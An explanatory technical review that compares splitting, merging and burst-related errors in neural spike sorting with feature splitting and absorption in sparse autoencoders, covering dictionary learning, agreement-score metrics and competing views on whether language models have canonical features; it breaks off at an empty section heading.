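# Splitting, merging and drift errors in spike sorting compared with feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

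## How spike sorters and sparse autoencoders work, and how their output is scored

Spike sorting means working out which nerve cells, or neurons, fired and when from the voltage that a probe records in the brain. A neuron signals by emitting spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode outside the cell picks up the spikes of every neuron near it, and a program called a spike sorter separates them. The program outputs a set of units, each of which is a set of spikes that it attributes to one neuron.

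Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do a similar job for large language models. Each layer of a language model produces an activation vector, a long list of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. These numbers are hard to interpret individually. An SAE is a small additional network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few components from a large set. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to one feature, meaning one property that the model represents, such as the text being in French.

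Spike sorters and SAEs make some mistakes that look alike. A spike sorter can split one neuron's spikes over several units, merge several neurons into one unit, miss spikes that overlap in time, or break up a unit when the probe moves relative to the tissue (drift). In SAE feature splitting, several narrow components in a larger SAE replace one broad component from a smaller SAE. In feature absorption, a general component does not activate on some of its cases because a more specific component covers them. Neuroscientists have studied sorting errors using recordings in which they know when at least one cell fired, but nobody has a comparable answer for the features of a language model. Whether the neuroscientists' findings apply to SAEs depends on how similar the two methods are and how each field counts errors.

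### From voltage to units

Almost all current sorters share five steps. *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) lists them as preprocessing, peak detection, feature extraction, clustering and template matching. A typical input comes from a Neuropixels probe, a thin shank with 384 recording channels, each sampled 30,000 times a second.

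During preprocessing, the software first filters out frequencies that spikes do not occupy. A code example in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* keeps the band from 300 to 6,000 Hz. The software then subtracts the median across channels to remove shared noise, and often "whitens" the data so that the remaining noise is uncorrelated across channels. Some sorters also estimate and correct for probe motion at this stage.

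Next, the sorter detects peaks, usually with a threshold of five median absolute deviations, a measure of noise that large spikes barely affect. Because one spike appears on many neighbouring channels, the sorter keeps only the largest peak within a small region of space and time. Matched filtering instead searches for typical spike shapes. In simulated recordings, Garcia and colleagues found that it detected more of the small spikes but did worse on very large ones, possibly because two overlapping large spikes produce an atypical shape.

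Around each peak, the sorter cuts out a short stretch of voltage called the waveform. A waveform with dozens of samples is a point in a space with dozens of dimensions. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* (Suárez-Barrera, Bayones and colleagues, 2025) explains that distances between points stop being informative in such spaces, which makes clustering unreliable. Sorters therefore compress each waveform to a handful of numbers, most often by singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions along which the waveforms vary most. Neuroscientists call these numbers features, but they are unrelated to the features of a language model.

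Clustering then groups the compressed waveforms. As Suárez-Barrera and colleagues state, it assumes that spikes from the same neuron look similar and spikes from different neurons look different. This assumption fails when two neighbouring cells have nearly the same waveform, in which case they may be merged into one unit. It also fails when a single cell's waveform changes during the recording, and that cell may be split into several units. The sorter then averages the waveforms in each group on each of the probe's channels to produce the unit's template.

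Modern sorters use the peaks from the earlier step only to build the templates. The final spike times come from template matching, a second pass through the whole recording. The sorter compares every template with the signal at every moment, subtracts the best fit, and searches the remainder in the same way until nothing fits well enough. Subtraction also gives the sorter a chance of separating overlapping spikes. Template matching does not by itself correct errors in the set of templates. If clustering has produced two templates for one neuron, template matching will divide that neuron's spikes between them.

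### From activations to latents

SAEs are motivated by two ideas about language models. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. Superposition is the idea that a model can represent more features than this space has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. If both ideas hold, an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, which the SAE is meant to recover.

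Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard equations. Let $a$ be an activation vector with $D$ entries, and let the SAE have $L$ components, or latents. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

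Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how far the activation points in the direction one latent detects. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a latent fires only when the match outweighs its bias. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction one latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets.

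Training adjusts all of these to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity; in the classic version, $\mathcal{S}$ is the sum of the latents' firing strengths, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each activation. The last term is optional and discourages latents from going dead, meaning that they never fire.

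This loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions but has no term for whether latents match features, so researchers have to check the match after training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats the decoder's columns as candidate estimates of feature directions. It also distinguishes the SAE's width, which the researcher chooses, from the unknown number of features in the model.

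### The shared form

Both methods describe a signal as a sum of learned components, only a few of which are active at once, plus a remainder. Finding the components and their coefficients together is a classic problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published online in 2024) traces it to Olshausen and Field, who used it to model biological neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) classes SAEs as a variant of dictionary learning. SpikeInterface, a widely used spike-sorting package, describes template matching in the same terms, with a dictionary of templates, or "atoms", that explains the recording as a linear sum plus residual noise.

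The link is more than a matter of words. Song, Flores and Ba (2018), in *Spike Sorting by Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, wrote the whole of spike sorting as a dictionary-learning problem. Their model of the voltage $y$ at time $n$ on one electrode is

$$y[n] = \sum_{c=1}^{C} x_c[n] * h_c[n] + \varepsilon[n]$$

where $h_c$ is the template of neuron $c$, $x_c$ is a signal that is zero except at that neuron's spikes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The asterisk stands for convolution: it places a copy of the template at each spike time, scaled to that spike's size. Cutting the recording into windows $Y_j$ and collecting every time-shifted copy of every template in a matrix $H$ gives the optimisation problem

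$$\min_{H,\,X} \sum_j \lVert Y_j - H X_j \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X_j \rVert_0 \le \beta$$

The constraint caps the number of spikes in each window. Without a constraint of this kind, the problem has no unique solution. Song and colleagues justify the cap on biological grounds, because a neuron cannot fire again during its refractory period, which lasts roughly a millisecond after a spike, and most neurons fire at low rates.

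The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the templates fixed, it finds the spikes by orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the template copy that best fits the residual and then refits all the copies picked so far. Plain matching pursuit, which many sorters use, can register a spike at the same place twice because it skips the refitting. With the spikes fixed, the algorithm updates each template to fit the waveforms it represents. On simulated data with three neurons, the algorithm recovered the true templates almost exactly. On a recording from a rat's hippocampus, where a second electrode inside one cell supplied that cell's true spike times, it missed under 2% of the spikes, comparable to existing methods.

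These were easy tests. The simulation started from noisy copies of the right templates, and in both cases the researchers fixed the number of neurons beforehand. The theorem guarantees that the templates converge on the true ones, but only with a good starting point, few simultaneous spikes and dissimilar templates. Song and colleagues concede that the last condition is hard to meet, since neighbouring neurons can have very similar waveforms. The work does establish that spike sorting can be stated, without distortion, as the problem an SAE addresses.

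An autoencoder that sorts spikes closes most of the remaining gap. Tolooshams, Dey and Ba (2020), in *Deep Residual Autoencoders for Expectation Maximization-inspired Dictionary Learning*, which first circulated in 2019, built a network with a sparse code in the middle and a linear decoder whose weights are the spike templates. The encoder repeats one update many times. Starting from a code $x_0 = 0$, the basic version of the update is

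$$x_t = \mathcal{S}_b\!\left(x_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{\ell} H^{\mathsf T}(y - H x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets the step size and $\mathcal{S}_b$ shrinks every value towards zero by an amount $b$, wiping out the small ones. If the code cannot be negative, this shrinking is a ReLU with a bias. The first pass then reduces to $x_1 = \text{ReLU}(H^{\mathsf T} y / \ell - b)$, which is the encoder of an ordinary SAE whose encoder weights are a scaled copy of its decoder weights. In other words, an SAE takes a single step of a calculation that the spike-sorting network runs 180 times on simulated data and 600 times on a real recording.

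On a simulated recording of four neurons, some with very similar waveforms, the network learned templates that were indistinguishable from the true ones. Another autoencoder, with only three encoder steps and separate encoder and decoder weights, reconstructed the same data very well but failed to learn the templates. Tolooshams and colleagues attribute the difference to those two design choices. The result shows that low reconstruction error does not prove that the learned components are correct, even when the data has only four true components.

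Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same gap in SAEs. They tested a type of SAE that picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next, much as template matching does. Of all the types they tried, it gave the best reconstructions but some of the poorest matches to the true features. Iterating the encoder seems to have hurt here, although it helped in the spike-sorting case. Dictionary size may explain the difference. The spike-sorting network had exactly one filter per neuron, while these SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so the latents could not have matched every feature, and a more flexible encoder could use many wrong directions to improve reconstruction.

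The table below lines the two methods up part by part.

| | Spike sorting | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Voltage over time on the probe's channels | One activation vector per token |
| Component | Template | Decoder direction of a latent |
| Coefficient | Time and size of a spike | Strength with which a latent fires |
| Why few are active at once | Refractory period, low firing rates | Assumption that few features apply to a given token |
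| Number of components | Usually found by clustering | Chosen before training |
| What a correct component stands for | One cell | One property that the model represents |

The last row matters most. A template is correct if it belongs to one cell, and that cell exists whether or not anybody sorts its spikes. An experimenter can record it with a second electrode. Features are not known to exist independently in this way. It is a hypothesis that a model represents properties as separate directions, and even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether "dog" is one feature or a family of features for breeds. A sorter that divides a neuron between two units has therefore made an error by any standard, but it takes further argument to show that an SAE has made one when it replaces one latent with two.

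The two methods also differ in how many sources they try to separate relative to the dimension of their input. In the simplified setting of their theorem, Song and colleagues consider it unreasonable to separate more neurons than a waveform has samples. SAEs attempt a similar separation, since under superposition a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions.

### Where the known answers come from

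In spike sorting, ground truth means spike times known independently of the sorter. Neuroscientists get it in three ways, each with its own limits.

In a paired recording, the probe records as usual while a second electrode, placed against or inside one neuron, registers every spike it fires. This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only one cell. The sorter may return hundreds of other units, and the experimenter cannot tell which of them are real. SpikeInterface's *Spampinato mice retina mea252ch pair recording*, a worked analysis of such data, therefore configures the scoring software not to treat the ground truth as exhaustive.

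In a simulation, the researcher knows when every neuron fired. Garcia and colleagues' generator gives each artificial neuron a position, a firing rate and its own waveform, adds noise, and can move the whole population past the probe to imitate drift. In hybrid recordings, researchers inject spikes with known times into a real recording, so the background is real and the injected spikes are the ground truth. As in paired recordings, the spike times of the other neurons in the tissue remain unknown.

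SAEs have two substitutes, one of which is synthetic data, the counterpart of a simulated recording. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso construct artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, their generator selects which features fire, gives each a strength and adds up the scaled directions. It can make features tend to fire together or arrange them in hierarchies, so that a "golden retriever" feature fires only when its parent "dog" does. The linear representation hypothesis holds in these data by construction, so an SAE that fails on them has failed under the conditions it was designed for. An SAE that succeeds must still be tested on a real model.

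The other substitute is labelled concepts. Researchers take text in which they know where some property occurs, run it through a real language model, and test whether a latent fires in those places. Like a paired recording, this supplies one known answer at a time in otherwise natural data. The evidence is less direct, though, because the second electrode in a paired recording measures the neuron itself, while a label shows only that the property is present in the text. The model may not represent that property as a single feature.

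### The agreement score

Given true spike times and a sorter's output, how should one score the result? The common convention is the one in SpikeInterface's *Comparison module*. The software takes each pair of a true neuron $i$ and a sorted unit $k$ and counts the spikes that coincide to within 0.4 milliseconds. Call that count $m_{ik}$, and let $n_i$ and $n_k$ be the total numbers of spikes in the neuron and in the unit. The agreement score is

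$$\text{agreement}(i,k) = \frac{m_{ik}}{n_i + n_k - m_{ik}}$$

The agreement score between a neuron and a unit is the number of spikes they share divided by the number that belong to either. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the unit misses the neuron's spikes and when it contains spikes from elsewhere. Once the software has paired the neuron with the unit, the same quantity is called accuracy. Precision and recall measure the two kinds of mistake separately. Precision is the share of the unit's spikes that are correct, and recall is the share of the neuron's spikes that the unit includes. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, which describes a public benchmark site, uses a tolerance of one millisecond when matching spike times and reports that the results are rather insensitive to the exact value.

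Agreement can be much lower than precision and recall. If a neuron fires 1,000 spikes and a unit contains 700 of them plus 300 spikes from other sources, precision and recall are both 0.7, but agreement is 700 divided by 1,300, or 0.54.

SpikeInterface then pairs neurons with units using one of two methods. The Hungarian method, named after a standard assignment algorithm, finds the best overall pairing in which no neuron or unit appears more than once. By default it discards any pair that scores below 0.5. The "best match" method pairs each neuron with the unit that agrees with it most, regardless of the other pairings, with a minimum score of 0.1. Several neurons can then share a unit, so this method exposes merges, but it counts some spikes more than once.

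Units, too, receive labels, according to how they score:

- A well-detected unit has an accuracy above 0.8. (The documentation is not quite consistent here, as one of its code examples uses 0.95.)
- A redundant unit has an agreement of at least 0.2 with some neuron but is not that neuron's best match. It may be a fragment of a split neuron or a duplicate.
- An over-merged unit has an agreement of at least 0.2 with more than one neuron.
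- A false positive unit matches nothing and agrees poorly with every neuron.

Labelling a unit a false positive makes sense only when the ground truth is complete. In a paired recording, a unit that matches no known neuron may come from a real neuron that wasn't identified.

### A split and a merge worked through

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes, and the sorter puts 700 of them in unit A and the other 300 in unit B, with no spikes from other neurons in either. Unit A scores 700 / (1,000 + 700 − 700) = 0.7, and unit B scores 0.3. The Hungarian method pairs the neuron with A and reports a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7. It would report the same values if the sorter had found A and missed the other 300 spikes. The only sign of the split is that unit B is labelled redundant, so a reader who looks only at each neuron's accuracy will miss it. SpikeInterface lists this among the method's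 drawbacks.

To score above 0.5 with a neuron, a unit must contain more than half of that neuron's spikes. Two units cannot both do so unless they share events, so at the default threshold the second piece of a split neuron cannot qualify for a match under any method. In a three-way split, there may be no match at all. If a neuron's 1,000 spikes fall into units of 400, 350 and 250, no unit reaches 0.5, and the Hungarian method lists the neuron as unmatched even though the sorter detected every spike.

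If the split is instead 850 and 150, the larger unit scores 0.85 and counts as well detected. The smaller scores 0.15, below the 0.2 required for the redundant label, so it counts as a false positive even though all 150 of its spikes are real and come from one neuron. A high count of false positive units may therefore mean that a sorter is creating units from noise, or only that it is splitting small fragments off good units.

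In a merge, one unit might hold all 600 spikes fired by one neuron and all 400 fired by another. The agreement scores are 600 / (600 + 1,000 − 600) = 0.6 and 400 / (400 + 1,000 − 400) = 0.4. Both exceed 0.2, so the unit is over-merged. The Hungarian method matches the unit to the first neuron and leaves the second unmatched, while the best match method matches it to both, which shows the merge.

Lopsided merges go undetected, just as lopsided splits do. If a unit combines 850 spikes from one neuron with 150 from another, the scores are 0.85 and 0.15, and the unit counts as well detected even though it contains a whole second neuron. Under the default thresholds, this happens with every undetected clean merge of two complete neurons, because when the smaller share is below 0.2, the larger is above 0.8. A neuron that fires rarely is therefore the easiest to lose unnoticed.

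### Scoring an SAE against known features

*SynthSAEBench* scores sparse autoencoders by the same logic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first use the Hungarian method to pair latents with true features one to one, and report the average similarity of the paired directions. They then match each latent to the feature whose direction is closest to its own, and compute the latent's precision and recall as a detector of that feature. Spike sorting's best match method works in the opposite direction, starting from each neuron and finding the sorted unit that matches it best.

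Which errors a score reveals depends on whether it matches each latent to a feature or each feature to a latent. The worked examples above can be applied to an SAE in which each latent is matched to the feature closest to it in direction. Suppose a feature that occurs 1,000 times is split between two latents, one firing on 700 of those occasions and the other on the remaining 300. Both latents are matched to that feature, so their recalls of 0.7 and 0.3 both enter the average. The split also lowers uniqueness, a separate measure that divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents. Now suppose one latent fires for two features that never occur together, 600 times for the first and 400 times for the second, and its direction is closer to the first. Its precision for the first feature is 0.6, but the second feature is left out of the calculation because no latent is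 matched to it.

The two fields also summarise precision and recall differently. SAE researchers tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, while spike sorters report accuracy. For a single unit or latent the conversion is exact:

$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{1 + A}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy. A unit that just reaches the 0.8 needed to count as well detected has an F1 of 0.89. The best SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested averaged about 0.88, so their typical latent sits near the line at which a spike sorter's unit would pass, although an average can hide a wide spread. Simple classifiers that they trained on the same activations, with the true labels supplied, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The information needed to detect those features was in the data, and the SAEs had failed to extract all of it.

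## Three views of what the resemblance shows

There are three ways to read the resemblance between sorting errors and SAE failures. If language models have real features, splitting and absorption may be errors of method, as sorting errors are. If no correct set of features exists, an SAE cannot get the set wrong, and the comparison with neurons is misleading. A third view is that the right set depends on what a researcher wants to do with it. Each view comes from debates within one field or the other, so applying it to the comparison takes some extrapolation.

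### Features are real and SAEs recover them imperfectly

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs fail to recover a language model's true features whenever those features form a hierarchy, such as "starts with S" being the parent of "short".

Their clearest evidence is a small controlled experiment. They built artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall firing rate at 5%. After this, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 combined the directions of both features. The other two latents still recovered their features perfectly.

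The sparsity penalty explains the result. Firing one latent incurs a smaller penalty than firing two, and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setup. More training would therefore not help, but a different objective might.

Some spike sorting errors also have a known cause and a predictable result, such as the splits that follow a change in a neuron's waveform. If features are as real as neurons, SAE researchers can hope to find the causes of SAE errors and remove them one at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on synthetic data give this some early support. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, though no type of SAE scored perfectly. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it, which makes it more likely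 to give general features their own latents.

Some evidence also suggests that features are more than a product of one SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small language models that differed only in their random starting points. They paired each latent from one model with the most similar latent from the other. The median correlation between paired activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the individual entries of the models' activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models, but they remain agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features. They also recognise that the training method could produce the same artefacts twice.

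The main weakness of this view is that the features in the four-feature experiment counted as true because the researchers had put them there, and nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model.

### There may be no correct set of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a correct set of units, which they call canonical, must be unique, complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (nothing in it breaks down into smaller parts). The neurons near a probe come close to meeting all three conditions because there is one set of cells, the list of them is finite, and a cell cannot be divided into smaller units that fire spikes.

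Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE produces a canonical set. Their smaller SAEs missed information that larger ones captured, but latents in the larger ones could often be broken down into simpler parts. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In their illustration, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because fewer are active at once, so making an SAE bigger can take it further from the basic features.

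The experiments by Leask and colleagues are evidence that SAEs do not find canonical units, but not that such units do not exist. A researcher who believes in true features could therefore accept all of their results. The colour example has six basic features, and the nine-latent SAE is wrong when compared with those six. Leask and colleagues also blame the sparsity penalty, as Chanin and colleagues do for absorption. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they call for other methods of looking for them.

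The stronger claim, that there is nothing to find, needs a separate argument. Bricken and colleagues suggest one possibility, that some features are continuous. If a model represents the time of day as a position on a curve, an SAE could cover the curve with ten latents or a hundred, and neither number would be correct. They note that this might explain why latents keep splitting as SAEs grow, and that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question. Spike sorting does not have this problem because neurons are discrete cells.

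A further problem with uniqueness is how to tell whether two SAEs have found the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, point out that researchers can compare latents by their directions, by when they fire or by their effects on the model's output. They prove that even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. Leask and colleagues compared latents by direction. This choice probably made little difference, because they checked two of their SAEs and found that direction and firing agreed closely for latents with similar directions. In spike sorting, researchers can compare the spike times from two sorters to find out whether both identified the same neuron, but with SAEs they first have to decide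 which measure defines "the same feature".

Demba Ba, who co-wrote both dictionary-learning papers on spike sorting described earlier, has raised a related doubt about neuroscience. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025) describe DUNL, a sparse autoencoder designed to break neural activity down into overlapping responses to different events rather than to sort spikes. For example, it can separate the part of a dopamine neuron's response that reflects the value of a stimulus from the part that reflects its salience. Researchers need such a tool because one neuron often encodes several things at once, much as one entry of a language model's activation vector does.

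The essay links this work to the use of SAEs on language models and asks of the components extracted in both cases, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?" It leaves the question open, noting that a person typically has to label the components. Ba and colleagues propose studying brains and AI models on well-defined tasks, such as puzzles and games, which would narrow down the algorithms either could be using.

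Their essay points to perhaps the best reason to distrust the comparison with spike sorting. Researchers can read every entry of a language model's activation vector exactly, so they have no mixture of electrical signals to untangle. An SAE is arguably closer to the step after sorting, when neuroscientists already know which neuron fired and want to know what it encodes. The mathematics is similar at both steps, but a second electrode can confirm only that a neuron fired, not what the firing represents.

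### The right level of detail depends on the purpose

The idea that SAEs of different sizes suit different purposes goes back to Bricken and colleagues, who trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same small model. They compared the number of latents to resolution. A small SAE summarises the model's features, and a larger one replaces broad latents with narrower ones. A researcher could use the small one to find a type of behaviour and the larger one to study it closely.

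In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of true features, which smaller SAEs approximate. They also noticed that latents could both split and merge from one SAE size to the next, so the sizes did not form a neat tree. Leask and colleagues drop the idealised set but keep the practical advice to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task.

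Neuroscientists have taken the same idea further by not sorting spikes at all. Sorting is slow, and it has drawbacks even when it works fairly well. *Assessing the Information Content of Individual Spikes in Population-Level Models* (2025) notes that most methods discard spikes they cannot assign confidently, and that sorting errors bias later estimates. In *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting* (2019), Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues analyzed recordings from monkey motor cortex by counting every time the voltage on an electrode crossed a threshold, regardless of which neuron was responsible. In effect, they deliberately merged all the neurons near each electrode.

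They asked whether this distorts the activity of the population as a whole. If each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, the population's activity at any moment is a point, and during an arm movement the point traces a path. The path is fairly simple. In a basic reaching task, 10 to 15 dimensions account for about 90% of the variation in average activity, even though the monkey's motor cortex contains many millions of neurons.

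According to the theory of random projections, a simple path keeps nearly the same shape if the original coordinates give way to a smaller number of random sums of them. An electrode that adds up the spikes of its neighbours provides such a sum. Trautmann and colleagues define the distortion $\epsilon$ as the largest fractional error in the distance between any two points on the paths. The theory predicts that $\epsilon^2$ increases linearly with

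$$\frac{1}{M}\ln\!\left(\frac{CT}{\tau}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of electrodes, $C$ is the number of different movements, $T$ is the length of a trial and $\tau$ is roughly how long the path takes to bend. More electrodes reduce the distortion quickly, while longer or more varied experiments increase it only slowly. The recordings followed this relationship. The method fails, however, if neurons on the same electrode have opposite preferences, because their responses cancel out. Trautmann and colleagues found no sign of this in their data.

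Trautmann and colleagues then repeated three published studies without sorting. One had found that motor cortex activity rotates during reaching. The plane with the clearest rotation captured 23% of the variance with sorted neurons and 21% to 23% without sorting. Another had found that activity before a movement stays mostly in directions that do not drive the muscles, with 5.6 times as much variance there as in the directions that do. Without sorting, the ratio was 3.84 at the most permissive threshold. At two stricter thresholds it was about 2 and no longer statistically significant on the original study's most conservative measure. Trautmann and colleagues count this as a successful replication and expect that more electrodes would restore the significance. The lower ratios could also mean that merging neurons weakens some effects.

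Other research suggests that merging does lose useful information. Thresholding merges neurons, but it also picks up small spikes that no sorter could assign, and the information in those spikes can hide the loss. *Sums of Spike Waveform Features for Motor Decoding*, a 2017 study of monkeys, found that sorted spikes and threshold crossings were about equally good for decoding movement, but that sorting was clearly better once the comparison controlled for the small spikes.

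*Bypassing spike sorting* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), which Trautmann co-wrote, describes a compromise between spike sorting and threshold crossings. Its decoder uses each spike's size and estimated location to give it a probability of belonging to each of several groups, without assigning it to one neuron. In a single macaque recording, the decoder explained about 60% of the variance in the force of the animal's arm, compared with 30% for sorted spikes and 20% for threshold crossings. It also predicted movement better than both alternatives across 20 recordings from mice. Information about where a spike came from seems to be valuable, even if a sorter's all-or-nothing assignments are not the best way to use it.

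Trautmann and colleagues stress that questions about individual neurons still require sorting. Suárez-Barrera and colleagues illustrate why with two neurons that respond differently to a task. If the two are merged, the combined unit can appear unrelated to the task.

None of these researchers doubts that neurons are real, but even when everyone agrees that a cluster is a merge, whether the merge matters can depend on the purpose. This may also be true of SAEs. Training a simple classifier directly on a model's activations is the closest equivalent of skipping spike sorting. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE they tested could match such a classifier at recognising the first letter of a word, so researchers who already know what they are looking for may not need an SAE. SAEs are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, but then there is no task to help researchers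 choose the right SAE size.

Choosing a size to suit the purpose does not excuse every failure. Chanin and colleagues do not consider it a problem in itself if one latent for words starting with L splits into two, for upper and lower case. But a latent for words starting with S that misses "short" is a problem, because it is not simply a coarser or finer version of a feature. A researcher who relied on a latent with similar gaps to detect bias or deception could miss cases without knowing.

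### Where the views disagree

When a sorter splits a neuron, it hides the fact that all the spikes came from one cell, but when a latent splits, the narrower latents may reflect a difference that matters to the model. Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and in machine learning text. The first made words like "denominator" more likely to come next, and the second made "dataset" more likely. If the model treats the two cases separately, the error was in the smaller SAE, which had merged them into a single latent.

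Similar errors may have different causes. Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty, whereas a sorter may split a neuron because its waveform changed. Two errors can have the same precision and recall and still need different remedies. If the causes differ, a method's success in spike sorting is weak evidence that it will work for SAEs.

The views also differ on whether an independent check is possible. Chanin and colleagues come closest to one by intervening on a real model. They removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent for "short", and the latent no longer had a significant effect on whether the model named the right first letter. Like a second electrode, this intervention tests the source directly. However, they found the direction by training a classifier on their own labels, so the test cannot show that the model has exactly one feature for starting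 with S.

The three views also differ on whether better methods will remove the errors. If features are real, SAEs of different designs and sizes should agree more as they improve. If there is no correct set of features, fixing one failure may only produce another, and any agreement may come from shared training choices. If the correct set depends on the purpose, a method could improve at one task and get worse at another without contradiction. Adjusting existing SAEs is unlikely to settle the question, since Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds they tested, across a range of sizes and levels of sparsity.

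## One neuron in several units and one feature in several latents

Many neurons fire in bursts, which are runs of spikes a few milliseconds apart. A burst can cause a spike sorter to split one neuron into two units even if the probe never moves. An SAE can likewise represent one property with several latents, and the two results look similar when researchers score them. But the causes are only partly similar, and it is harder to show that the SAE's result is an error.

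### How a burst splits a neuron

The first spike of a burst is usually the largest. The next one comes before the cell has fully recovered, so it is smaller and often broader, and later spikes may shrink further.

The sorter compresses each spike's waveform to a few numbers, so each spike can be treated as a point. If all of a neuron's spikes had the same underlying shape, the points would form a cluster whose spread came only from background noise. During a burst, the spikes get smaller, which also shifts their points in one direction. Whether the cluster has one peak or two depends on the size of this shift compared with the noise. Suppose half of a neuron's spikes are first spikes with an average height of 100 microvolts, the other half are later spikes, and noise scatters each group with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Two equal bell curves form a single peak unless their centres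 are more than two standard deviations apart. The cluster therefore stretches but keeps one peak if the later spikes average 85 microvolts, and has two peaks if they average 70.

How the sorter handles this cluster depends on its assumptions. Some methods assume that each neuron has one fixed waveform and that noise is equally strong in every direction. Clusters would then be round, so these methods are likely to cover a stretched cluster with two round ones. Other methods allow a cluster to have almost any shape as long as it has one peak, so they keep a stretched cluster whole but divide one with two peaks. Either way, a split produces two templates, one for early spikes and one for late ones.

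Fee, Mitra and Kleinfeld (1996), in *Variability of Extracellular Spike Waveforms of Cortical Neurons*, measured how common such changes in shape are. They used pairs of fine wires to record from the whisker area of the cortex in awake rats, and grouped each unit's spikes by the time since its previous spike. In roughly half of the units, the waveform changed systematically with this interval. Spikes that followed within 10 milliseconds were typically broader than spikes that followed a pause of more than 100. One formula described the change:

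$$V(\tau) = V_L - (V_L - V_S)\,e^{-\tau/\tau_0}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time since the previous spike, $V_L$ is the average waveform after a long pause, $V_S$ is the average waveform after a short one, and $\tau_0$ sets how quickly the cell recovers. For one unit, $\tau_0$ was 22 milliseconds, so a spike 5 milliseconds after the previous one shows about 80% of the full change, and a spike 100 milliseconds after it shows about 1%.

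Fee and colleagues often saw these changes in units that did not burst, so bursts seem to be an extreme case of something more general. The noise also had more than a thousand times as much variance in some directions as in others. They concluded that an algorithm that assumes round, Gaussian clusters is likely to split one neuron into several units. Their companion paper, *Automatic sorting of multiple unit neuronal signals* (1996), presents a sorting procedure designed for this variation. They did not record from inside the cells, so their evidence shows that waveforms change but not how many neurons a sorter would split as a result.

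MountainSort, a sorter described by Chung, Magland and colleagues (2017) in *A Fully Automated Approach to Spike Sorting*, is more permissive and divides a group of spikes only when a statistical test finds more than one peak in their distribution. Chung and colleagues report that nearly all neurons form a single cluster. Most of the exceptions arise when the first spike of a burst is larger than the rest and has a different shape. MountainSort splits such a neuron by design and then uses spike timing to flag the pieces. In a 45-minute recording from a rat's hippocampus, it rejoined one such pair and ended with 24 units. The true units in that recording are unknown, but the single rejoined pair suggests that a flexible clustering method can keep burst splits rare, even in a region known for bursting.

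A split halves a neuron's apparent firing rate. It also puts the early spikes of each burst in one unit and the late spikes in another, so the first unit regularly fires a few milliseconds before the second. An analyst could mistake this for one cell driving another. Chung and colleagues cite Quirk and Wilson's *Interaction between spike waveform classification and temporal sequence detection* (1999) as part of their evidence that waveforms vary within bursts. They also cite it for a related danger, that spikes assigned to the wrong unit can produce false correlations between neurons.

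### The same cells recorded from inside and outside

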